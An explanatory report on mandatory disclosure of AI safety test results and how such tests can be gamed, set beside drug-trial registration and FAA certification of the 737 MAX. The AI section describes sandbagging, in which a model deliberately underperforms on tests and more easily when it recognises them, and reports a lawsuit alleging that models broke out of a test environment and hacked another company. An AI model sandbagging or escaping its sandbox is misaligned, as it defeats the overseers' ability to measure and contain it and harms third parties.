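# Mandatory disclosure of AI safety test results, and how the tests can be gamed

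## Safety tests, filed reports and published results

Mandatory disclosure of AI safety test results means that the companies that build the most capable AI models must by law report how those models did in safety tests. The companies test a model before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. For several years, most of them reported the results only because they had promised to. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest companies to publish summaries, and New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted related rules. Drug makers and aircraft makers have had such duties for much longer. An AI company usually designs, runs, scores and writes up its own tests, which gives it many ways to get a reassuring result from an unsafe model.

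The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and two definitions are in use. Sixteen organisations made voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These cover models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). California's law instead covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later rounds of training, according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company can argue under the Seoul wording that its new model is not a frontier model because a better one exists. A count of operations is harder to dispute, but it misses capable models trained with fewer operations.

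A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to do it, or whether safeguards prevent it from doing it. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the first two as how a model could behave and how it would behave.

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do. A tester might give the model a program with a known security hole, ask it to break in, and count the successes. A propensity test measures what the model tends to do when nothing forces it either way. Meta ran one on Llama 3, measuring how readily the model complied with requests for harmful content. A safeguard test measures whether the protections hold when someone works to defeat them. Paskov and colleagues point out that Meta's evaluation did not cover this. Yet a user can cheaply remove Llama 3's safeguards by fine-tuning, which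 means training the model a little further on chosen examples. A safeguard test would have fine-tuned a copy, repeated the same harmful requests, and counted how many it still refused.

Each of these tests supports a different argument for releasing a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the arguments that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that it is unlikely to attempt harm, or that other measures would prevent the harm. The first is the simplest, but it fails as models improve. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a cyber rating of "critical", the highest level in its own scheme. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), that rating means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. A developer whose model has such a rating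 can no longer argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, so the safety argument has to rest on the model's tendencies and its safeguards.

### From a test to a report

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could carry out cyberattacks. This developer and its figures are invented, but real developers face the same choices.

A developer has no test results to report on a danger, such as cyberattacks, unless that danger is on its list of risks. Developers keep these lists in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do about them. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 lists four: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that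 nobody had yet named.

The developer next chooses a test, which could be a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme), red-teaming (experts try to provoke harmful behaviour) or an uplift study (people attempt a task with and without the model's help). It picks a benchmark of 50 hacking tasks, and controls how hard they are and how closely they resemble a real attack. It also controls the training data, which may contain the test questions or close copies of them (known as contamination). A holdout set, meaning questions the developer never sees, guards against this.

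The developer must then pick a checkpoint to test, which is a saved version of the model from one point in its training. An early checkpoint leaves time for long tests, but the public will get a later one that may be more capable. The developer also decides whether to test a version that has already been trained to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses to hack scores zero on a hacking task even if it is capable of completing it.

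Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out everything the model can do, using prompts, tools, computing budget or extra training. The model solves 5 of the 50 tasks with one attempt and no way to run code, but 20 with a command line and a large budget. Prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding (software that lets a model take many steps and use tools) can all change results substantially, but in 2024 Paskov and colleagues found no protocols for using or documenting them. A low score can also come from sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer can make the model sandbag, or the model can do it on its own, more easily if it has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test.

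Results vary from run to run even when nothing else changes. Paskov and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten runs of the same science benchmark gave noisy scores. A small benchmark adds more uncertainty. For a score of 20 out of 50, or 40%, the standard error is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50, about 7 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval is roughly 26% to 54%. The developer decides how many runs to pay for and whether to report the average, the best or the last.

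Scoring rules can change a reported score more than chance does. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt at any task scores about 10% if only the first attempt counts. If any success in ten attempts counts, its expected score is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The second figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can try again.

The developer then compares the score with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back. If the threshold is 50%, a score of 40% falls below it, although the top of the interval does not. The developer writes the threshold itself. Every company in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored under 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. Pre-registration, which means recording what will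 be tested and how it will be judged before the results are known, would at least stop a developer from changing the threshold afterwards.

A company's release decision need not follow from the comparison. Most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, so a rival's release could become a reason to release their own models.

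The model report comes last. In it, a developer describes the model's safety tests and their results. Companies often call it a system card or a model card. The invented developer can write that its model solved 40% of the tasks and stayed below the threshold. That sentence is true, but a reader cannot learn from it which checkpoint the developer tested, with what budget or over how many runs. An external evaluator, a person or organization from outside the company who tests the model or checks the company's tests, could fill in some of these details. But most of the American state laws and bills leave outside evaluation optional, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026.

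### Filing, publication and approval

Filing means giving test results to an authority, whether or not the public sees them, while publication means making them available to everyone. California's law uses both. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses inside the company. The state exempts the second summary from public records requests.

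Publishing test results lets rival firms and independent researchers look for mistakes, but a detailed account of a hacking test may help hackers or give away trade secrets. A report filed with an agency can include more detail, but the public then depends on the agency having people who can understand it. The Seoul signatories agreed to be open with the public except where openness would raise risk or expose sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree, and to share more detailed material with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

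Approval is a stronger power than either, because the developer cannot release the model until an authority consents. California's reporting duty does not require approval. A developer must follow its own framework, but it can publish an alarming result and release the model on the same day if the framework allows that. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes this arrangement as trusting companies to manage risk and disclose their evidence while government bodies check the claims.

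MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that President Trump's order of June 2026 provided for voluntary government access to models before wider release and ruled out compulsory licensing. A bill introduced in Congress that November would come much closer to requiring government approval. The National Security Agency would first review a model, and the developer could generally release it only if it carried out the agency's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline.

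### Two directions of incentive

Developers usually want high scores on tests of ability and low scores on tests of danger. High ability scores attract customers, and when Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". A high score on a dangerous-capability test, however, can bring extra safeguards, delay and government attention. According to CSIS, after reports in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, the White House briefly explored a government review before release, and in June the government blocked access to the model for people who were not US citizens.

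Developers want high scores on programming tests and low scores on hacking tests, but the same skill often drives both. A model that is good at finding faults in code to repair them is also good at finding faults to exploit. A developer therefore has a reason to work hard at drawing out the model's ability when it measures programming, and to make less effort when it measures hacking. Whether a high or a low score is reassuring depends on the kind of test, and so does the error that could produce that score falsely.

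| Test | Result the developer would like | Errors that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | High score | Contamination; reporting the best of many runs |
| Dangerous capability | Low score | Weak elicitation; refusals counted as inability; sandbagging |
| Propensity | Little misbehaviour | Training on the test scenarios; a model that recognises the test |
| Safeguards | Few successful attacks | Unskilled attackers; too little time |

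Companies sometimes have an incentive to overstate a model's danger. A frightening result can advertise how powerful the model is, and a company that sells cyber defence tools may welcome a high hacking score. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that every error in a danger test understates the danger.

### From promises to legal duties

Public reporting of safety tests began as a promise in July 2023, when several leading companies agreed with the Biden administration to publish a report for every significant new model. Each report would include the company's safety evaluations and any dangerous-capability results it could responsibly disclose. But *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), the text of the agreement, covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, and it set no deadline for the reports. Google and other companies accepted a G7 code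 of conduct with a similar reporting promise in October 2023, and the Seoul commitments of 2024 added thresholds and published safety frameworks.

In 2025, OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research product weeks after launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model report, and told reporters on April 2 that one was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release, and seems to have published a longer report only in late June. Critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 similarly thin. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models beat it on many benchmarks.

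That August, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, and to publish its reports on a fixed timetable. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. It is hard to say who was right about the delay, because the 2023 wording set no deadline and a late report still fulfils the promise. The complaint about the report's content is stronger, because the lawmakers said the card had no real detail on external evaluations, and the Seoul signatories had promised to explain how outsiders took part.

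California's legislators passed SB 53 a month later. They found that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. Since January 1, 2026, the act has required developers to publish the report no later than the model's release.

In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four listed dangers. In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had since released several models, including Astra, without publishing any tiers, and that it had omitted the promised assessment of loss of control. OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident of its compliance, and it had published evaluations of the same models under an older framework. The allegation remains the watchdog's alone, and Stelling and colleagues had already noted that the law does not make clear what counts as violating a company's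 framework.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI that November over how it ran its tests, not over a missing report. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance because in July OpenAI's models broke out of a flawed test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face.

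## How drug trial results are registered and reported

Drug makers in the United States report clinical trials, which test treatments on people, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and to the public. The FDA, which decides whether a company may sell a drug, receives the plan for each trial and later the raw data. The public gets a summary on ClinicalTrials.gov, a website that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs, and sometimes an article in a medical journal. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 made posting results on the website mandatory, and a detailed regulation, 42 CFR Part 11, has applied since January 2017.

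### Registering a trial and its main outcome

Suppose a company tests a new antidepressant by giving half the patients the drug and half a placebo (an inactive pill). The company could measure patients' scores on a depression scale, the share who recover, their sleep, their anxiety and many other things. Suppose the drug does nothing, and each measure has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit. With ten independent measures, the chance that at least one shows a benefit is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Real measures overlap, so the chance would be lower. But a company that picked its main measure after seeing the data could still often make a useless drug look effective.

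Pre-registration prevents a company from choosing a trial's main measure after seeing the results. The company names a primary outcome in advance, which is the measure that matters most in judging the trial, such as the average change in depression score after eight weeks. It can also name less important secondary outcomes, such as sleep quality. If only sleep improves, anyone who reads the registry entry can see that sleep was not the main measure.

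*Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), a federal rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a company to register its trial no later than 21 days after the first patient enrols. The entry gives the drug, the design of the trial, the number of patients, the expected completion dates, and every primary and secondary outcome. The NIH posts a drug trial's entry within 30 days. The company can edit the entry later, but ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the earlier versions public, so a reader can see whether the primary outcome changed during the trial.

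Medical journals set a stricter deadline. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* reports that since 2005, journals belonging to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors have refused to publish a trial unless researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Many researchers still register late or not at all. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials with completion dates from 2014 to 2017 and found that only 64% had been registered in advance.

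Each trial has one responsible party, normally the sponsor. The sponsor can pass the duty to the lead scientist, but only if that scientist controls the data and has the right to publish the results. Universities, hospitals and government agencies have the same duty as drug companies, according to ClinicalTrials.gov's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The rule covers only trials with a link to the United States, such as a site in the country or a drug made there. It exempts phase 1 trials, which are usually the first small tests of a drug in people, and small feasibility studies of medical devices. Some of the earliest safety findings in humans can therefore stay off the public record.

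### What the FDA receives

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) describes how the FDA's system works. A company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use to support an application to sell a drug. The protocol, or written plan for the trial, must set out beforehand exactly how the company will collect and analyse the data. When the company applies for approval, it must report the results from those methods and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians then analyse themselves.

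The analysis plan matters because a company can change a result without changing the outcome it measures. Suppose 60 of the 300 patients in the antidepressant trial drop out, most of them because the drug made them feel sick. The drug may look effective if the company counts only the patients who finished, but the benefit may disappear if it counts the dropouts as patients who did not improve. A statistician who has the original plan and each patient's data can check which method the company promised to use and try the other one.

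The FDA can insist on all this because a company cannot sell the drug without its approval. If the company abandons the drug, it files no application, and the agency never gets that full set of data. Trials that a company runs after approval also fall outside the original application.

The FDA releases its medical and statistical reviews of approved drugs to the public, but these can have gaps. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* used the Freedom of Information Act to request everything the FDA could release on six antidepressants. The agency's reply left out the average improvement in nine trials, and in all nine the drug had failed to beat the placebo by a statistically significant margin. The paper found figures for four of the nine on a drug company's website.

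### What the public receives, and when

A company must normally submit summary results to ClinicalTrials.gov within one year of the trial's primary completion date, when the last patient is measured for the primary outcome. The NIH posts the results within 30 days of submission. If the primary completion date is on or after January 18, 2017, the company must submit results even if the FDA never approved the drug.

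The Code of Federal Regulations requires the company to submit the number of patients who started and finished in each group, the results for every primary and secondary outcome, and each planned statistical analysis it carried out. The company must label any outcome it added after the fact. It must list all serious adverse events (such as deaths, hospital stays and lasting disabilities), any other adverse event that affected more than 5% of a group, and deaths from any cause. It must also disclose whether a contract stops the lead scientist from discussing the results.

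The company must attach the protocol and the statistical analysis plan, including amendments, to its results, but can redact trade secrets and confidential business information. It does not have to post either document when it registers the trial. Until it reports results, the public knows what the company will measure but may not know how it will handle dropouts or which statistical test it will use.

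| | FDA | Public, on ClinicalTrials.gov |
|---|---|---|
| Planned outcomes | In the protocol, before the trial | Soon after the first patient enrols |
| Analysis plan | In the protocol, before the trial | With the results, minus trade secrets |
| Results | With the application for approval | Usually within a year of the primary completion date |
| Raw data | Yes | Not required |
| A drug the company abandons | No application, so no full data | Summary results still due |

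A company can delay its results by certifying that it is seeking approval for the drug, or may do so later. The results are then due 30 days after approval or two years after the certificate is filed, whichever comes first. A company that files the certificate just before the one-year deadline can keep its results off the website for almost three years after the primary completion date. The NIH can also extend a deadline for good cause.

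Full waivers are harder to obtain. The company has to show extraordinary circumstances and explain why a waiver would be consistent with public health or serve national security. If the government agrees, the health secretary must explain the waiver to Congress. The NIH also notes it on the trial's public record, so outsiders can tell whether missing results were lawfully withheld.

### How journal articles differed from the FDA's files

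Turner and colleagues used the difference between the FDA's records and the public's to measure publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often than unfavourable ones. They took the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article on each trial. They then compared the FDA's judgement on the primary outcome with the result presented first in the article.

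The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, which it judged negative or questionable, only three appeared in journals as unfavourable results, 11 appeared as if they had succeeded, and 22 did not appear at all. A doctor who read the journals would have seen successes in 94% of trials (48 of 51), while the FDA's figure was 51% (38 of 74).

The 11 misleading articles are examples of outcome switching. In each trial, the drug had not shown a statistically significant benefit on the primary outcome, and the article presented a more favorable result as the main finding. Nine articles left out the result for the original primary outcome, and two gave it less prominence.

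Turner and colleagues also calculated how much the bias exaggerated the drugs' benefit. They used a standard measure of effect size, the difference between the drug and placebo groups' average results divided by the spread of patients' results. The effect size was 0.31 across all the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. The drugs still beat the placebo on average, but by less than doctors would have believed. The researchers could not establish who caused the bias. Journal editors may have rejected some of the 22 missing trials because the results were dull. Editors are less likely to have caused the 11 switched outcomes, since authors usually decide which result to put first.

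Most of these drugs reached the market before journals or the law required registration. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis with four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of their 30 trials positive and 15 negative. Journals reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the negative ones in line with the FDA's verdict. Those seven were 47% of the negative trials, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The exaggeration in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05.

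The improvement followed the new registration rules, but this does not prove that the rules caused it. The newer trials were about three times as large, and 15 negative trials is a small sample. The improvement was also uneven: both positive trials of one drug, vilazodone, appeared in journals, but none of its five negative trials did. The paper gives registry numbers only for the two positive trials. This is consistent with the idea that registration makes a trial harder to leave unpublished, but five trials of a single drug are too few to establish that.

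### Whether registration changes the results

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared trials from before and after registration became routine. It examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of the NIH. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, two (8%) did.

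None of the earlier trials was registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and all of the later ones were. Kaplan and Irvin suspected that earlier researchers had been freer to choose their most successful outcome after seeing the data. To test this, they checked the other outcomes in the 25 later trials and found that 12 trials had a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If researchers had presented those benefits as their main findings, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) would have counted as successes, depending on whether the 12 included the two that succeeded on their original main outcome. That is close to the success rate before 2000.

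The calculation shows only how outcome switching could have produced the earlier success rate, not that it did. Of the 30 earlier articles, 23 specified a primary outcome, but without a registry entry, readers could not tell whether the researchers had chosen it before or after seeing the results.

The comparison also cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some alternative explanations. For example, about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the later results can't be explained by a shift toward comparing new drugs with existing treatments. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new drug to help. The NHLBI had also become directly involved in designing and running nearly 80% of the trials, and its staff may have been more willing to test treatments that could fail.

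A further doubt is that some researchers may have registered their trials long after starting them. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, even if patients had already enrolled, and their tables give funding dates before 2000 for 18 of the 25 later trials. They also said that the study could not show cause. It is best read as evidence that positive results became less common at about the time registration began, along with a plausible explanation of why.

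Researchers can also ignore what they registered. Between October 2015 and January 2016, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019, *COMPare*) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals, all of which had endorsed a set of reporting standards. They compared each article with what the researchers had said beforehand that they would measure, and classed 58 of the trials as misreported. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the articles left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so, or about five of each per trial.

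Those totals combine primary and secondary outcomes, so an article that omits a minor sleep measure counts as misreported, as does one that replaces its main result. The 58 misreported trials therefore did not necessarily reach false conclusions. But leading researchers often departed from their registered plans, and editors and peer reviewers let them. Goldacre and colleagues set out to send the journals a correction letter for every misreported trial.

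### Late and missing results

Many sponsors never post results. An early study, *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that only 13.4% of trials reported within 12 months of completion, and 38.3% had reported by September 2013. Some of the missing results were not legally required. After reviewing a sample, the researchers estimated that 45% of industry-funded trials did not have to report, compared with 6% of NIH-funded trials.

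*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) was the first full assessment of compliance under the 2017 regulation. It covered 4,209 trials with results due between March 2018 and September 2019, as the journalist Julie Steenhuysen reported. Sponsors posted results on time for 41% of the trials and late for roughly a quarter, and had still not posted them for about a third. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018. DeVito and colleagues thought weak enforcement was the likely reason.

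Universities, hospitals and governments broke the rule on reporting results far more often than drug companies did, and trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely to have their results reported on time, according to the science news site Scimex. Non-industry sponsors usually have less to gain commercially from hiding a failed drug, so neglect probably explains many of the missing results.

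In the most recent official count, the FDA (2026) found no results on ClinicalTrials.gov for 29.6% of the overdue trials that very likely fall under the law. That is only slightly better than the one-third that DeVito and colleagues found, though the two samples differ. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said companies were "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Some surely are, but a count of missing results cannot show how many were unfavourable.

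### Enforcement

On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily with their duty to report results. Some of the trials apparently had no results submitted, while others may not have finished the government's quality checks. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, says in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) that most of the institutions had never heard from the FDA about this duty before.

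In formal enforcement, the FDA first sends a Pre-Notice asking the sponsor to correct the problem. If that fails, it can issue a public Notice of Noncompliance, and a sponsor that does not act within 30 days may have to pay a fine. The law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* puts the legal maximum at $10,000 for all the violations in a single proceeding, while Citeline's *The FDA and trial results* puts it at $10,000 per day of noncompliance, which would come to $3.65 million over a year. Federal health agencies must also withhold grant money from institutions that have not filed.

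The FDA has rarely gone beyond the early steps of enforcement. It issued 232 Pre-Notices between 2013 and April 2026, and eight Notices of Noncompliance between 2021 and April 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. One of the eight went to the drug company Mezzion Pharma in January 2026. The FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* shows no fine against any of the eight recipients. It shows a response letter for each of the six oldest Notices, about four to ten months after the Notice.

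The number of fines is low because the FDA has chosen not to impose more. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the agency to issue more notices and impose fines where appropriate. In February 2024, the agency granted part of the petition. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, it made the Pre-Notices public but would not commit to fines, citing its discretion. A sponsor weighing the risk would see that the possible fine is large but very unlikely to be imposed.

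### What made the system work

Reporting has worked best inside the FDA's approval process. A company seeking approval for a drug has a strong reason to file complete results, because the agency can refuse to approve the drug. A sponsor that fails to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov usually receives a letter at most. A company could therefore file a failed antidepressant trial with the FDA but not publish it in a journal.

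The FDA could recognise a switched outcome only because the company had specified the original one in advance in its protocol. Registration gave outsiders a weaker version of the same check. The COMPare team found missing outcomes by comparing published articles with registered plans, without needing access to any company's files. But the check works only if someone makes the comparison, and the journals' own reviewers often had not.

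A public list of the trials that researchers have begun makes missing results visible. Before such lists existed, a reader who found 20 favourable articles on a drug could not tell whether researchers had run 20 trials or 40. The FDA could calculate its 29.6% figure and contact the people responsible because each overdue trial had an entry with a completion date and a named responsible party. Such counts exclude unregistered trials.

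FDA statisticians have the patients' raw data, so they can rerun the analysis and tell whether the company dropped inconvenient patients before calculating its averages. ClinicalTrials.gov staff can send back a table that does not add up, but they cannot detect dropped patients from a table of averages.

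## How aircraft makers prove compliance to a regulator

Before airlines in the United States can fly a new model of airliner, its manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets the government's safety rules. The FAA then approves the design by issuing a type certificate. The FDA relies mainly on data that drug companies collect, but the FAA can also inspect the aircraft itself and have its own pilots fly it. The public sees very little of this evidence.

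Boeing's 737 MAX received its certificate in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved a software function that Boeing had extended during flight tests without updating its safety assessment.

### From application to certificate

Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR, *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*) sets out the procedure. The FAA first fixes the certification basis, the list of safety rules the design must meet. These are normally the rules in force on the day the manufacturer applies. An application for an airliner lasts five years, so a company cannot apply early and keep old rules indefinitely. If the existing rules don't cover a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it, which must provide an equivalent level of safety.

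The manufacturer and the FAA then agree on a means of compliance for each rule, such as a calculation, a laboratory test or a test flight. FAA documents called advisory circulars describe acceptable methods, but a company can propose others. The two sides record their positions on difficult points in issue papers and must close every issue paper before the FAA grants a certificate, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities did that review after the crashes.

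To show that a wing can bear one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service, a manufacturer writes a test plan that states the load, how it will be applied and what result counts as a pass. The FAA, or someone acting for it, approves the plan before the test. Because the pass criterion is set in advance, as in a pre-registered drug trial, the company cannot decide afterwards that a slightly weaker wing was good enough.

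A conformity inspection then checks that the test wing matches the drawings. The manufacturer must confirm that the materials, parts and manufacturing process match the design, and must give the FAA a statement saying so. Without this check, a company could test a wing made of thicker metal than the one it plans to sell. Nobody may alter the wing between the manufacturer's check and the FAA's test unless the FAA agrees. According to eCFR's *Inspection and tests*, as of August 2026 the FAA can make any inspection or test it needs to determine compliance.

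FAA staff or their delegates witness important ground tests. For flight tests, the manufacturer flies the aircraft first and sends the FAA a report signed by its test pilot. The manufacturer then makes any further flights the FAA finds necessary, often with FAA pilots at the controls. An airliner with a new type of turbine engine must fly for at least 300 hours to show that it is reliable, and other airliners for at least 150. The manufacturer must stop flight testing if its test pilot is unwilling to continue, or if it finds a violation that could make further data meaningless.

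Tests cannot cover every possible failure, so the manufacturer also writes a safety assessment. Its engineers list the ways each system could fail and grade the effects as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. On the 737 MAX, a hazardous failure could have a probability of at most 1 in 10 million (usually counted per hour of flight), while the limit for a minor one was 1 in 1,000. Less severe grades also require less analysis, and a minor failure needs no numerical analysis, so if an engineer grades a failure too low, anyone checking the assessment is less likely to find the mistake.

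At the end, the manufacturer signs a statement that begins "I certify that we have complied with all applicable requirements", using the wording prescribed in the FAA's *AC 21-51* (2011). The FAA must then find for itself that the design meets the rules, or makes up for any shortfall in some other way, and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe.

The duty to report continues once the aircraft is in service. A manufacturer has 24 hours to tell the FAA about certain failures, including fires, engine failures and flight-control faults that make the aircraft harder to fly. But the 24 hours begin only when the manufacturer itself determines that one has occurred. It does not have to report a failure that it attributes to poor maintenance or misuse.

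### What reaches the public

Part 21 requires manufacturers to send evidence to the FAA but doesn't require them to publish it. An outsider can read the special conditions and the type certificate data sheet, a short document that lists the rules applied to the aircraft. Aviation has no equivalent of ClinicalTrials.gov, where anyone can compare a planned test with its result. After the MAX crashes, the passenger group FlyersRights sued for the documents behind the FAA's decision to let the plane fly again. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed the agency to withhold them as confidential commercial information.

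Secrecy may make engineers more willing to put a problem in writing, but outsiders then cannot catch what the regulator misses. Even the public data sheet can mislead. The MAX's sheet indicated that a rule on cockpit equipment applied to the whole aircraft, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had applied it only in part. The reviewers discovered this by spending two weeks going through compliance documents that Boeing held.

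### Delegation to the manufacturer's own staff

Federal law lets the FAA authorise private individuals and companies to make some findings of compliance on its behalf, and most other aviation regulators have similar arrangements. Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization programme, some Boeing employees decided whether parts of Boeing's own designs complied with the rules.

Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, some of whom were new to the work. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. At the start of the MAX project, the FAA delegated acceptance of about 40% of the certification plans, and it delegated more as the project went on. It initially kept the safety documents related to the flight-control function involved in the crashes, but later delegated those too.

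Boeing's delegated staff could not easily take doubts about a design to the FAA. Under Boeing's procedures, they were to try to settle a problem internally first. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand a documented method of compliance, and then had to summarise the conversation for their own organisation. The FAA office interviewed delegated staff and found that some had come under undue pressure.

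The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. On the MAX, it found that the FAA knew too little about the new flight-control function to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Its members believed, in hindsight, that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The staffing figures help explain why that involvement was limited.

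### How MCAS changed during development

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. In 2012, Boeing applied to amend that certificate to cover the MAX, under the FAA's Changed Product Rule. Under this rule, a manufacturer has to show that its changes, and any areas they affect, meet current requirements, with some exceptions, but it does not have to reassess the rest of the aircraft. This saves a company from proving again that an unchanged door works, but it relies on someone correctly deciding what a change affects.

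New engines and other changes altered how the MAX flew. In some high-speed manoeuvres, its handling risked falling short of FAA requirements. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS responded to a sensor that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air.

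During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall, in which the wing loses lift because its angle of attack is too high. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds to correct this. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, wrote that MCAS had changed from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

Boeing recorded these changes in successive versions of the software requirements. Revision C covered only high speeds, Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. But Boeing's safety assessment stopped at Revision C, and the reviewers found no documented analysis of risks or failures in the MCAS software after that. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need for a new assessment when it added low speeds.

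### Old evidence for a new design

Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already used a version of it. The 737 MAX's version differed in important ways, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought Boeing should have presented it to the FAA as a new feature. Boeing also reused parts of the safety assessment for the previous generation of 737, which had no MCAS, without properly checking that they still applied.

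The angle-of-attack sensors had not changed from the earlier 737, and no change to the aircraft affected them, so the Changed Product Rule gave Boeing no reason to look at them again. But MCAS, the new function, relied on only one sensor at a time, and a wrong reading could make it push the nose down in ordinary flight. An assessment of everything MCAS depended on would have included the sensors.

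Boeing had analysed only the worst combination of sensor failures it could think of, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. It had already graded that combination as catastrophic, so adding MCAS could not raise the grade, and the company left the analysis as it was. It therefore missed that MCAS had made a single false reading dangerous, and a single false reading is much more likely. If each sensor failed independently on one flight in 100,000, for example, both would fail together on one flight in 10 billion, and a failure of the one sensor MCAS was using would be 100,000 times as likely.

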